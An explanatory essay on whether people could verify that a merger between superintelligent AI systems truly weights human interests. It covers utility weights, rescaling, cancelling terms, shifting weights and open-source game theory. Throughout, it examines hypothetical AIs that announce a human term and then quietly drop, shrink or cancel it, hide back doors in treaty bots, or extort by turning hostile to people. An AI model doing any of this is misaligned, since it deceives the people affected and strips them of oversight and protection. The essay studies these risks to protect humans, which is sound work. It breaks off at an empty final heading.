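# Verifying that a merger between AI systems gives weight to human interests

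## Why AI systems might merge, and where humans stand in the bargain

A merger between AI systems is a proposed way for two or more powerful AIs to settle a conflict without fighting. They would design one successor, agree on what it will pursue, and hand it everything they control. Nobody has seen this happen. The idea comes from mailing-list posts, blog essays and a few papers about what superintelligent systems (those far more capable than any human at nearly every task) might do when their goals clash.

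Suppose one such system aims to build as much computing hardware as possible, and another aims to build as many telescopes as possible. They announce that they have agreed to merge into a successor that will build both and also give some weight to human welfare. They publish the successor's code, but it consists of trillions of numbers, and no person can work out from them what the successor will do. The promise may be true, or the two AIs may have made it to keep people quiet until the handover. Hardly anyone has written about how people could tell which, so most of the useful material comes from work on related problems.

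### What the merged system would pursue

Writers on mergers usually describe an AI's goals with a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the AI wants more. Here, "wants" describes only which outcomes the AI steers towards, not whether it has feelings.

The parties combine two utility functions by multiplying each by a number, called its weight, and adding the results. Suppose the merged system in the example can choose among three plans, and the two AIs have agreed on weights of 0.6 for hardware and 0.4 for telescopes.

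| Plan | Hardware AI's utility | Telescope AI's utility | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware everywhere | 100 | 0 | 60 |
| Telescopes everywhere | 0 | 100 | 40 |
| Telescopes on mountains, hardware elsewhere | 80 | 70 | 76 |

The merged system picks the mixed plan, and would do so for any hardware weight between about 0.27 and 0.78. Outside that range, it would build only one of the two things, so the AI systems have reason to bargain over the weights. A promise to humans adds a human term to the sum, which is a number representing human interests in each outcome, multiplied by its own weight. How much a given weight would deliver for humans is a separate problem.

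Combining the parties' interests is more complicated when they disagree about facts. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) considers two players who build a machine to act for them both. It looks for policies that are Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy would serve one player better without serving the other worse. If the players share the same beliefs, the machine can use a weighted sum of their interests with fixed weights. If they don't, it has to judge each player's interests by that player's own beliefs, and the weights have to shift over time towards whichever player better predicted what the machine later observed.

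In the example, suppose the hardware AI gave a 10% chance to something that then happens, and the telescope AI gave it 80%. Multiplying the old weights by those forecasts gives 0.06 and 0.32, which rescale to about 0.16 and 0.84. That is enough to make the merged system build only telescopes. Both AIs might still agree to this in advance, since each expects its own forecasts to be more accurate. It looks like a bad bet for humans, because if the human term's weight were likewise tied to human forecasts, it would shrink whenever the AIs predicted better than people.

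### Why merge at all

The definition of merging goes back to *trade or merge?* (Wei Dai, 2008), a post on the SL4 mailing list that starts from two companies that want to cooperate. If they trade, they pay for bargaining and for enforcing contracts, and they miss some good deals because each knows things the other doesn't. Merging removes some of those costs but raises agency costs, the continuing expense of getting managers and employees to act for the owners.

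Two AIs face the same choice, but Dai thought merging would suit them far better. They would create a third AI that tries to maximise a weighted average of their utility functions, then transfer all their information and physical assets to it. The third AI has no interests apart from the agreed ones, so the agency costs don't recur, provided each side has checked it during construction. Dai concluded from this that any society of AIs may end up merging voluntarily into a single agent.

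Dai also considered minds that cannot merge but can rewrite themselves. A group of them could adopt a common utility function, perhaps with a trusted third party to verify the rewrites. That process might stall once only two blocs remain, because there would be no third party left. People who want an outside opinion on a merger between the last two great powers would have the same problem.

Dai's post does not settle how the weights are set. One answer is the "value handshake", which the blogger Scott Alexander describes in an essay (Astral Codex Ten Podcast, 2018). A human-built AI that wants paperclips meets an alien AI that wants thumbtacks, and both can predict roughly how a war between them would go. If they agree that the paperclip AI has a 60% chance of winning, they can skip the war and build a successor that values paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60/40 mix. Neither side risks annihilation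 or wastes matter on weapons. The mix is also better than splitting the territory, because the successor can put each resource to the use it suits best and can face any newcomer as one power.

If each party's weight in a merger follows its odds of victory, humans facing superintelligent systems get a weight of about zero. So if a merger does include a term for human interests, something other than the balance of force must explain it.

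### Whether shared law would protect humans anyway

Some people think humans won't need a place in the AIs' goals. The economist Robin Hanson argued this in *Prefer Law To Values* (2009), comparing the prospect of living among vastly more capable robots to choosing a country to retire to. A retiree has few skills to sell and needn't care much what the locals value, as long as the locals respect property. Hanson argued that humans could live comfortably on what they own if the robots keep the peace with them through the same law the robots use among themselves.

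Hanson said little about why powerful robots would keep obeying that law. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* offers a mechanism. Under law, the members of a large group commit to side with whoever is attacked in a smaller fight. Anyone who wants to rob a weak minority must first recruit a group with most of the power, and each attempt to recruit someone risks exposure and punishment. Recruits also worry about precedent, since a coalition that has robbed one minority can more easily rob the next. This mechanism doesn't require empathy, so it could work among machines. It fails if one agent has more power than all the others combined, and it weakens if society has one obvious dividing line, because then everyone can expect the others to join in and the robbery looks like a one-off.

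A merger would bring about both conditions. It leaves one agent with most of the power, and humans as the obvious outsiders.

Dai later challenged Hanson's premise in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019), arguing that AIs able to combine their utility functions have no reason to use laws to keep peace among themselves, much less the laws they share with people. If so, trying to protect people by preserving human legal institutions into the AI era would probably be futile. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that even AIs that stay separate could respect each other's property and ignore ours, just as a person can take a hen's eggs without getting a reputation as a thief.

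Guive Assadi gives the best recent reply in *The case for AI property rights* (2026). He asks why the other American states don't seize the wealth of Alaska, which he puts at roughly $1 trillion. They could change the constitution to allow it, and they would easily win a civil war. His main explanation is that seizing it would wreck everyone's trust in property. AIs that own things would have the same reason to leave humans alone, even after human labour is worthless.

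Assadi also doubts that AIs will coordinate well enough to escape this logic. Even perfectly rational parties keep secrets and struggle to bind their future selves. Neural networks are opaque even to themselves, he says, so sharing them may not prove much. He also considers "treaty bots", AIs that the parties to an agreement design together to enforce it. He notes that one party could hide a back door in the bot, or that a less sophisticated party might be unable to inspect it properly.

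The disagreement is mostly about how well AIs can coordinate, and how soon. Assadi concedes that his proposal works better if AI power grows gradually, and he puts the chance of an explosion of self-improving software at only 5–10%. If he is right, mergers may come late or never, and law would have time to help. But his doubts about treaty bots also suggest that humans couldn't verify a merger once it is under way, because if one superintelligence could hide a back door from another, people would certainly miss it.

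Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, argues that if laws are to bind after humans have lost all leverage, they must be enforced either by another AI, in which case it matters whether that AI cares about humans, or by a constraint inside the AI itself. After a full merger there is no other AI. Legal protection then becomes much the same as the promised weight on human interests, because both depend on what is in the merged system.

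### Represented, bargaining or merely named

Humans could stand in three different positions towards a merger, and their chances of having the promise checked differ a good deal between them.

Humans do best if an AI that values them takes part in the bargaining. Suppose the hardware AI's utility function already includes human welfare. Human interests then enter the merger as part of that AI's share, so when it checks that the merged system honours its share, it also checks theirs. This arrangement has two weaknesses. The first is that the AI may care about something measurable that only resembles human welfare. Mohseni calculates the effect in a bargaining model where an AI's alignment runs from 0 (no care for humans) to 1 (care for nothing else). An AI with alignment 0.5 whose measure tracks human welfare with a fidelity of 0.5 bargains exactly like an AI with alignment of one third. Such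 an AI could inspect the merged system honestly, find its own goal intact, and pass the error on to the merged system.

Dai described the other weak spot in a 2019 post. A corrigible AI, one that lets humans shut it down or change how it works, seemingly couldn't merge with an AI that doesn't allow this. The safeguards that make an AI a trustworthy representative might therefore keep it out of a merger, or put pressure on its makers to remove them.

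Several writers hope that humans could instead bargain for themselves. Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, hold property and bring tort claims, so that humans and AIs can build up a habit of small, mutually profitable deals. Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, proposes replacing one-sided control, which she thinks teaches AIs to deceive, with a social contract. Thompson (2025) argues that rivalry between superintelligences would restrain them, because people could flee from a predatory one to its competitors. He also argues that even a lone superintelligence would have a stake in what humans produce.

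All of these seem to need humans to have something to offer or to threaten. In Mohseni's model, an AI that doesn't care about humans will leave them at least as well off as they were before AI only if *x* is less than 1 − *θ* + *γ*. Here *x* is the share of all resources that humans need to be that well off, *θ* is the fraction of its full output that the AI can manage without human help, and *γ* is the fraction of its potential output that humans could destroy if talks broke down. Say humans need a fifth of all resources, the AI can manage 90% of its output alone, and humans could destroy 5%. Their leverage is then 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15, which is less than the 0.20 they need, so the AI would leave them worse off than before.

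In this model, competition between AIs for human partners raises the human share, but never above 1 − *θ*. A merger would end that competition and remove the rivals to whom Thompson's refugees could flee. Humans would then depend on the single superintelligence's stake in their output, which disappears as *θ* approaches 1. Mohseni advises securing commitments while humans can still halt the transition to more capable, independent AI. For a merger, that would mean demanding the human term, and some means of checking it, well before the handover.

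The opening example puts people in a weaker position than either of these. The two AIs name people as beneficiaries, but nobody represents them in the negotiation. Suppose the announced weights are 0.57 for hardware, 0.38 for telescopes and 0.05 for people. If the AIs quietly drop the human term and rescale the rest, the weights become 0.60 for hardware and 0.40 for telescopes. Both AIs gain, and the ratio between their weights stays the same.

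This matters because each AI has good reason to check the merged system and probably can. The hardware AI stands to lose everything if its rival has tampered with the design. It is about as clever as the rival, it can take part in the construction, and it can refuse to hand over its resources if it finds something wrong. The telescope AI is in the same position. But these inspections protect the AIs from each other. If both AIs agreed to leave out a term giving weight to human interests, the merged system would still pass both inspections. An AI that noticed the omission would gain nothing by reporting it unless it cared about people or wanted something from them.

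People may have no resources to withhold, and they may not understand the design they are offered. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that humans couldn't tell a design that cheats them from one that doesn't. This may be too pessimistic, since checking a design can be much easier than inventing one, and people might not have to do all the checking themselves.

People could try to read the merged system's code with whatever tools they have. They could ask for a mathematical proof that its goals include a term for human interests, in a form that a weaker mind can verify. They could test its behaviour and run an interpretability audit, which looks for a system's goals in its internal computations. A third AI with no part in the merger could inspect it. One of the merging AIs might be honest and tell people what the two agreed and built. People could also insist on supervising the work, from the first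 design until the merged system takes control.

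## What a promised weight on human interests commits the merged system to

All of these checks need something definite to look for. "Some weight on human welfare" is too loose, because a merged system could fit that description and still leave people with nothing. A checker has to establish five things:

1. The merged system's objective contains a human term.
2. The term refers to human interests, not to something that only resembles them.
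3. The term has a fixed scale, without which its weight means nothing.
4. Nothing else in the objective cancels it.
5. It changes what the merged system does.

People mostly care about the term's effect. A term that is missing, misdirected, shrunk or cancelled won't have the right effect, but a term without these faults can also fail because its weight is small.

### What a weight of 0.01 buys

Suppose the hardware AI and the telescope AI announce weights of 0.60 for hardware, 0.39 for telescopes and 0.01 for humans. The merged system has to divide one unit of resources among the three. The humans' share depends heavily on how each party's utility rises as its own share grows.

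If utility is linear, each extra unit of resources is worth as much as the one before. A unit spent on hardware then adds 0.60 to the weighted sum, a unit spent on telescopes adds 0.39, and a unit spent on people adds 0.01. The merged system therefore spends everything on hardware, as it would if the human term weren't there.

If utility is logarithmic, each doubling of a party's share adds the same utility, so a given gain matters less the more the party already has. The merged system therefore divides resources so that a small extra amount would add the same weighted utility whichever party received it. With shares *a* and *b* for the two AI systems and *h* for people, this happens when 0.60/*a* = 0.39/*b* = 0.01/*h*. The shares then equal the weights, and people get 1% of the resources.

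Now suppose the two AIs have linear utility but people are easy to satisfy. Human utility rises linearly from 0 to its maximum of 1 as the human share of resources rises from zero to one millionth, then stays at 1. Up to that point, resources given to people raise the sum at a rate of 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000 per unit, compared with 0.60 for hardware. The merged system therefore first gives people the one millionth that fully satisfies them, then spends the rest on hardware.

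| How utility grows with resources | Hardware | Telescopes | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear for all three | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Logarithmic for all three | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| Linear for the AIs, with people fully satisfied at one millionth | 0.999999 | 0 | 0.000001 |

In the bottom row people have a share 10,000 times smaller than in the row above, and yet they have everything they want.

The telescope AI gets nothing in two of the three cases, despite a weight of 0.39. It would be unlikely to agree to that, so AIs with linear utility would probably look for other terms, perhaps a lottery. In Critch's model of a jointly owned machine, the machine can choose at random between complete policies before it starts, and then stick to its choice. If the odds matched the announced weights, people would have a 1% chance of getting everything and a 99% chance of getting nothing. This is very different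 from a guaranteed 1% share, but the AIs could announce either one as "0.01".

A weight can also limit how much the merged system will sacrifice for people. If all three utility functions run from 0 to 1, the human term can never add more than 0.01 to the sum. That equals the weighted value of one sixtieth of the hardware AI's range, so the merged system would give up at most about 1.7% of the best possible hardware outcome for people's sake, even if meeting their needs required more.

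For an AI with linear utility and a whole universe to build in, sparing the Earth should mean giving up far less than 1.7%. An AI with other preferences might have to give up more. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on how groups with different values might trade after advanced AI arrives, notes that some parties may care about particular places or may want resources sooner rather than later. An AI that wanted resources soon would start with the nearest matter, which is where people live.

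### Whose interests, and which ones

People did well in the bottom row because a millionth of the resources was enough for them. Whether that share is enough depends on what the human term stands for. If it stands for comfortable, free lives for everyone alive at the time of the merger, the merged system can satisfy it with a small share of the resources. If it stands for as much human happiness as possible, more resources always allow more happy people, so utility is close to linear in resources and people may get nothing. With a small weight, people might be much better off under the modest definition.

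Forethought makes a similar point about moral views in general. Views that are easy to satisfy could be almost fully satisfied with a tiny share of cosmic resources, while people whose views value resources linearly have little to offer each other unless their goals happen to be compatible. But Forethought also suggests that enormous wealth could shift people's attention to the desires that are hardest to satisfy. A modest weight on human interests might therefore satisfy people today but not their descendants.

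Human interests are hard to define. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes "human values" as a notoriously imprecise phrase and says that the dominant approach in AI research is to replace it with human preferences. Preferences give a machine something to work with, but what people prefer can differ from what makes them happy. At present the two mostly agree, because health and wealth help with nearly any goal. Forethought expects this agreement to break down once technology allows people to optimise for one theory of the good life at the expense of others. A life optimised for pleasure, for example, might become uniform bliss, with hardly any preferences left to satisfy.

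A human term that matches human interests closely when it is checked before the handover could match them badly in the world the merged system goes on to build, so its fidelity, in Mohseni's sense, might not last.

The commitment also depends on who counts as human. Forethought imagines some people staying biological while others upload their minds to computers and alter themselves in many ways. A definition that excludes the altered people leaves them unprotected, but if it includes them, the merged system could meet its commitment by creating "humans" designed to be satisfied with few resources. Confirming that the weight is 0.01 doesn't solve either problem, because the weight applies to whoever the definition covers.

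### Utility has no natural scale

Dividing every number in an agent's utility function by 1,000 doesn't change the agent's choices, because those choices depend only on the relative sizes of the differences in utility between outcomes. The scale matters only when someone adds the function to another one.

Suppose the AIs divide human utility by 1,000 before putting it into the sum. The announced weight is still 0.01, but the effective weight is 0.00001, and someone who reads only the announced weights can't detect the change. In the logarithmic case, the human share drops from 1% to about 0.001%. In the case where people are easy to satisfy, dividing by 1,000 doesn't change what people get, because resources given to them still raise the sum by 10 per unit, compared with 0.60 for hardware. If the AIs divide by 100,000 instead, the rate for people falls to 0.1 and they get nothing.

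The same difficulty comes up for machines that act under several ethical theories at once, each weighted by how likely it is to be right. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) points out that if one theory uses "utils" and another "micro-utils", the second gets far too much influence. It also questions whether there is a common scale for theories as different as utilitarianism, which judges acts by their results, and deontology, which judges them by duties. Hardware, telescopes and human welfare don't have an obvious common unit either.

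One remedy is to rescale every utility function so that its worst outcome scores 0 and its best scores 1. *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (2019) notes that this kind of rescaling stops anyone from overshadowing the others by reporting extremely high numbers. But it doesn't determine which outcomes to include. If the AIs include a human paradise and a human hell that the merged system could never bring about, the human scores for all the realistic outcomes might fall between 0.500 and 0.501. The procedure would still look fair, but it would have the same effect as dividing the human scores by 1,000.

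Another remedy is to multiply the utilities instead of adding them, with the weights as exponents. The merged system would then maximise *a*^0.60 × *b*^0.39 × *h*^0.01. Dividing human utility by 1,000 shrinks every plan's score by the same factor, so it doesn't affect which plan is chosen. The shares also come out at 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01 even when all three utilities are linear. However, this remedy can fail if a utility's zero is set in the wrong place. Each utility is supposed to measure a party's gain over some baseline, usually what it would get if talks failed. If the AIs set the human baseline far too low, so that human utility runs from 1,000 to 1,001 instead of from 0 to 1, the human factor barely varies and people get nothing.

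How the AIs set the scale also affects how much a checker has to know. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a blog post on combining utility functions, separates individual methods, which rescale each function by itself, from collective ones, in which the scale of one function can depend on all the others. With an individual method, a checker could check the scale of the human term from that term alone, but a collective method would also require accurate copies of the two AIs' own utility functions, which the AIs may prefer to keep private.

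A large scale causes the opposite problem. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) studies cases where an ethical theory that an agent thinks unlikely still dictates what it does, because the theory assigns such huge values. The paper offers two alternatives to the weighted sum, one based on the median score and one on an average that trims the extremes. The two AIs might want such a rule as a safeguard against an oversized human term. But the hardware AI holds more than half of the total weight, so under a weighted median it would decide everything and the human term would have no effect.

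### Cancellation by the rest of the objective

Suppose the human term is well defined and properly scaled, but the hardware AI's own utility function includes −0.05 times human utility, perhaps because people often switch machines off. The merger multiplies that function by 0.60, which turns the −0.05 into −0.03. Adding the promised weight of 0.01 gives a total coefficient on human utility of −0.02. The merged system therefore prefers people to be worse off, even though everything the AIs announced about the human term is true.

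How bad this gets depends on how low human utility can go. If human utility is lowest when people have nothing, the merged system gives them nothing. If suffering can lower it further, the merged system would give up a little of what it otherwise values to cause some.

A slight dislike of people is enough to cancel the human term, because the hardware AI's coefficient only has to fall to −0.01/0.60, or about −0.017. A coefficient of +0.05 would instead raise the total to 0.04, and three quarters of the merged system's concern for people would come from the hardware AI rather than from the promised term. A merging AI's own slight concern or dislike for people can therefore matter more than the promised weight.

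The weight on human interests can be cancelled without an explicit negative term for them. If the hardware AI values undisturbed hardware, and people disturb hardware wherever they live, that preference may cancel the weight. So a checker has to examine the system's other terms as well as the human one.

An AI might even deliberately come to dislike people. Forethought warns that when parties with different values bargain, one can extort another by committing to make the world worse by the other's values. If the telescope AI cared about people, the hardware AI could gain leverage by making itself hostile to them. Forethought says that it hasn't studied threats in much depth and that little public writing on them exists, partly because researchers worry that drawing attention to threats makes them more likely.

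### Weights that shift with the evidence

So far we have assumed that the weights stay fixed once the AIs set them. Critch's 2017 result gives the AIs a reason to agree on weights that change over time.

His example is a robot that will divide a cake for Alice and Bob. Each of them values no cake at 0, half a cake at 20 and a whole cake at 30. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. If they agree to split the cake, each gets a value of 20. They could instead agree that Alice gets the whole cake if it looks red and Bob gets it if it looks green. Each then expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this bet to splitting the cake.

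No robot with fixed weights can carry out this agreement. If Alice's weight is between one third and two thirds, the robot always splits the cake. Below that range it favours Bob, above it Alice, and at the boundaries it can break ties by colour, but one of them still expects no more than 20. A Pareto-optimal robot has to multiply each person's starting weight by the probability that their beliefs gave to everything the robot has observed. Desai, Critch and Russell, in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, express the shift as a rule of proportion:

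current weight ∝ starting weight × probability given to the observations

The rule has the same form as Bayes' theorem, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, but here the evidence changes whose interests the machine serves. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) notes that the rule also holds for more than two parties.

Suppose a merger starts with a human weight of 0.05, and the two AIs share one model of the world with a combined weight of 0.95. After a series of observations, the human model has assigned them one hundredth of the probability that the AIs' model did. The human weight becomes 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005, against 0.95 for the AIs, and is still about 0.0005 after the weights are rescaled to add up to 1.

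A small daily advantage can compound into a hundredfold gap within months. If the AIs' model gives each day's events 5% more probability than the human model does, the gap passes 100 after 95 days. After a year it is about 54 million, and the human weight has fallen from 0.05 to about one billionth. The AIs could truthfully announce a weight of 0.05, build exactly what they announced, and leave people with almost no weight a year later. A checker therefore needs the rule for changing the weights as well as the starting weights.

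People don't have to accept this bet. The theorem assumes that each party knows what the others believe and still doesn't want to change its mind. That makes sense for Alice and Bob, but people who face a far better forecaster have good reason to adopt its forecasts. If the merged system uses one set of beliefs for everyone, the weights stay fixed, as in an older theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Humans could ask for a fixed weight and for the merged system to use its own best forecasts to judge what would be good for people.

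That means relying on what the AIs say about the future, at least until the handover. Critch lists honesty as an unsolved problem for his approach, since parties may gain by misreporting what they believe or want. In its summary of his paper, the research institute MIRI says the method gives a large advantage to whoever better predicts the system's observations, so parties might want to trade some of their control for information. In that trade, people would be the ones giving up weight, and they can't spare it.

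Critch also warns that Pareto optimality is a weak standard. A machine that serves one party and completely ignores the other is Pareto optimal, because any change that helped the neglected party would leave the favoured one worse off. So even if the AIs proved that their merger was Pareto optimal, people still wouldn't know whether it gave any weight to human interests.

### If there is no utility function to read

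All these calculations treat the merged system's objective as a formula with separate parts. Today's most capable AI systems are neural networks, huge arrays of numbers adjusted by training, and nobody has written a utility function into them. A commenter on Dai's 2019 post raised this as an objection to the idea of merging. Even if an advanced AI behaves as though it maximises utility, the function may be encoded in its network in a form that is hard to state.

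Dai replied that the AIs wouldn't need to state it. They could isolate the parts of their networks that encode their values and build a successor that maximises a weighted average of those parts' outputs. But they would probably have to understand what those parts contained to agree on the weights. If an AI's values couldn't be separated from the rest of it, Dai expected it to lose out to AIs that were nearly as intelligent and had cleaner designs, because those could merge and coordinate better.

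In a later discussion, Dai added that AIs that keep improving themselves will probably end up with an explicit record of their values, since that protects them against manipulation and accidental change. Even without utility functions, they could negotiate over a successor whose values are a compromise. Dai thought AIs with simple goals would find all of this easier, and considered that bad news.

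These replies make mergers between AIs seem more plausible, but they help the human term much less. The hardware AI might be able to extract its own values from its network and hand them over, but nobody knows how to extract a utility function from one human brain, let alone eight billion, and people may not have one. Kaj Sotala, a researcher interviewed by the Future of Life Institute, regards utility functions as descriptions of how people behave, not of what causes the behaviour. The AIs would have to build the human term from external evidence about people, and it could be the least accurate part of the merged system.

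Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, confirmed an earlier finding that language models' choices between pairs of outcomes fit a consistent set of utilities. But when they offered each model outcomes it had ranked highly as a reward for good work, no model did better on any task than when it was offered low-ranked outcomes or nothing. A merged system could likewise consistently favor human interests when asked to choose between outcomes, yet give them no weight while running a power grid.

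*Incoherent Values?* (2026) casts doubt on whether models have coherent values at all. It varied the options in models' choices step by step, in 100 series that it calls ladders, to test whether their preferences carried over to new cases. Larger models weren't reliably more coherent. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5.4-Mini scored 74.3% for coherence and the full GPT-5.4 scored 58.6%. Both models have since been superseded, and neither was built to carry out a negotiated bargain. Two superintelligent AIs would have strong reasons to give their successor more coherent values than these, at least in the parts that concern the two AIs themselves.

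Even if nobody can find a term for human interests inside the merged system, "weight" can still describe how it behaves. Suppose the system could save a town's water supply by slowing down a data centre. It does so when this reduces the data centre's output by 1%, but not when it reduces it by 2%. The most output it will give up for that benefit is therefore somewhere between 1% and 2%. If it makes similar trade-offs in many different situations, it makes sense to say that it gives human interests a certain weight.

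The mathematics supports this reading. Diffractor's blog post *Unifying Bargaining Notions (2/2)* explains how to recover the weights from an outcome alone. On a graph of every possible outcome, with one party's utility on each axis, the Pareto-optimal outcomes lie along the outer edge. The slope of a line that just touches the edge at the chosen outcome gives the ratio of the two weights. Where the edge has a corner, though, many such lines touch it, which is why a wide range of weights led to the same mixed plan in the opening example.

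For a small human weight this is a serious limitation. When people want only one millionth of the resources, the merged system provides it as long as the human weight is above 0.0000006, because 0.0000006 × 1,000,000 = 0.60, the rate for hardware. An observer who sees people get everything they want therefore can't distinguish the promised 0.01 from a weight 10,000 times smaller. This is a problem for any behavioural test of the finished system, because the difference would show only when people needed a larger share of the resources, and such occasions may be rare.

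People might do better to demand specific outcomes instead of a weight. They could require the merged system to leave them the Earth, a certain amount of sunlight, and the freedom to run their own affairs, however much this sets back the other goals. Such a promise doesn't depend on the scale of anyone's utility function, losing forecasting contests can't weaken it, and a checker would know what counts as breaking it. It still needs definitions of "people" and "freedom" that a superintelligence can't twist, and the AIs might refuse a guarantee that puts no limit on how much they could have to give up.

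## Program transparency: what AI systems can learn by reading each other's code

Two AIs that plan to merge need some reason to trust each other before they give up everything they control. Researchers in open-source game theory study one possible reason, program transparency, in which each program can read the other's code and act on what it finds. Their results suggest that AIs could make binding agreements where people would need a court. But nearly all of them concern very small games, not mergers, and the programs doing the checking are always parties to the deal.

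### Cooperation between programs that can read each other

The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose the hardware AI and the telescope AI each decide once, at the same time, whether to hand over all their resources or cheat by holding some back. The table lists the hardware AI's payoff first.

| | Telescope AI is honest | Telescope AI cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware AI is honest | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
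| Hardware AI cheats | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Each AI scores one point more by cheating, whatever the other does. So both cheat and get 0, although both would prefer the 2 they would get if both were honest. Game theorists call the honest move "cooperating" and cheating "defecting".

In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied a version in which each player submits a program instead of choosing a move, and each program reads the other's code before it acts. Two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different program while the other player's program stayed the same. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) recounts Tennenholtz's simplest example, a program that cooperates only if the other program is an exact copy of itself. If both players submit it, both get 2. If one player switches to any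 other program, the other player's program defects, and the player who switched gets 0 at best. This makes cooperation stable even though the players meet only once and nobody enforces it.

This program is too fragile to be much use. If one player renames a variable, the two programs no longer match and both defect. Two AIs from different companies would never match.

DupocBot, short for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation", avoids this problem. It searches all proofs up to a fixed length for one showing that the other program will cooperate with it. If it finds one, it cooperates; otherwise it defects. The other program can have completely different code, as long as its cooperation is easy enough to prove. If DupocBot's proof system proves only true statements, DupocBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

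### Why two DupocBots cooperate

DupocBot cooperates only if it first proves that its opponent will cooperate, so two copies playing each other seem to get stuck. When Critch and his co-authors presented this case to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, around 95% guessed that the search for a proof would fail and both programs would defect.

In fact both cooperate, if the limit on proof length is large enough. The argument goes roughly like this:

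1. Logicians know how to build sentences that refer to themselves. Take the sentence "If this sentence has a short proof, both programs will cooperate", and call it S.
2. Suppose S has a short proof. The programs can then extend it by a few lines into a proof that both will cooperate.
3. A DupocBot that finds such a proof does cooperate. So if S has a short proof, both programs cooperate. That is what S says, so S is true.
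4. The reasoning so far is itself a short proof of S. So S has a short proof, and both programs cooperate.

This is an application of Löb's theorem, a result in logic. If a proof system can show that a statement would be true if it had a proof, then the system can prove the statement. Here, a proof that the AI systems will agree would lead them to agree, so they can prove that they will agree, and they do.

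Defection can be self-fulfilling in the same way. CupodBot reverses DupocBot's rule by cooperating unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect. Two CupodBots defect against each other, even though CupodBot looks more trusting than DupocBot.

The result also holds for programs that aren't perfectly predictable. Critch and colleagues describe a version of DupocBot that cooperates with probability *q* once it has proved that the other program will cooperate with at least that probability. When two of these programs meet, the probability that both cooperate is at least 2*q* − 1, which is 90% when *q* is 95%. Searching through every possible proof takes impractically long, but if both programs try the known proof first, they finish in a fraction of a second.

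Even experts misjudge programs of this kind. Critch and his co-authors also described a program, only a few lines long, that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, the other program will defect". They set an easy exercise asking what it does against a program that always cooperates, and their answer was that it cooperates. But Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) proved in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that it defects against every program once the length limit is large enough. In logic, "if I cooperate, the other program will defect" counts as true whenever the program doesn't cooperate. A proof that the program will defect is therefore enough to make it defect, so this prophecy is self-fulfilling too.

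Duclaux and colleagues caught the mistake while rebuilding the theory in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. AI agents wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines, and the work took about two months. It also solved the open problem of what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns each program into the other and every proof into one of equal length, so the two programs must make opposite moves. DupocBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so DupocBot must defect and CupodBot must cooperate.

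One study of twelve programs settled 69 of the 78 possible pairings, which include each program paired with itself. The other nine depend on an unsolved problem about how long a proof must be to show that a search for some other proof will fail. Such a proof may have to be longer than any the search covers.

### How much the programs need to see

In practice, an AI might know only that its counterpart belongs to the same model family, or it might be able to question the counterpart without seeing inside it. Duclaux and colleagues model this by giving each program a list of probabilities for which program it is facing, instead of the other program's code. Each program also has a level of caution. With caution 0.8, it cooperates only if there is at least an 80% chance that the other program is one it would cooperate with if it knew for certain what it was facing.

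Transparency here is the share of the uncertainty about the other program that this information removes, on average. The experiments used eight programs. At transparency 0, a program has no information about its opponent, which is equally likely to be any of the eight. At 0.48, the remaining uncertainty is about the same as with three equally likely opponents, and at 1 there is none.

The researchers produced the probabilities in two ways. Two programs were hard to tell apart in the behavioural version if they made the same moves against most opponents, and in the code version if their code had a similar structure. For each level of caution, the researchers raised transparency from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 and found every equilibrium. They also simulated populations in which programs that earned more became more common. The table shows the lowest transparency at which full cooperation was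 an equilibrium.

| Caution | Behavioural version | Code version |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At or above these thresholds, every simulated population ended up fully cooperative. Below them, none did, and nearly all ended in mutual defection. The change was abrupt. In the behavioural version with caution at 0.8, mutual defection was the only equilibrium outcome at a transparency of 0.47, but every population cooperated at 0.48.

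These numbers come from eight toy programs, so we can't use them to estimate how much two real AIs would need to know about each other. They also depend on an assumption about the unsolved problem of proof length. Under the opposite assumption, populations still cooperate at high transparency, but there is no single threshold. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium at every level of transparency, so greater transparency makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

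The effect of transparency depends on what the programs see of each other, as well as how much. Duclaux and colleagues prove that transparency changes nothing if each player can always replace its program with one that looks the same to the other player but makes a different move. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players then still defect. Their example is a player who sees only how a program behaves on a set of tests, since the program can behave differently in any situation it can distinguish from the tests.

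### Language models as readers of code

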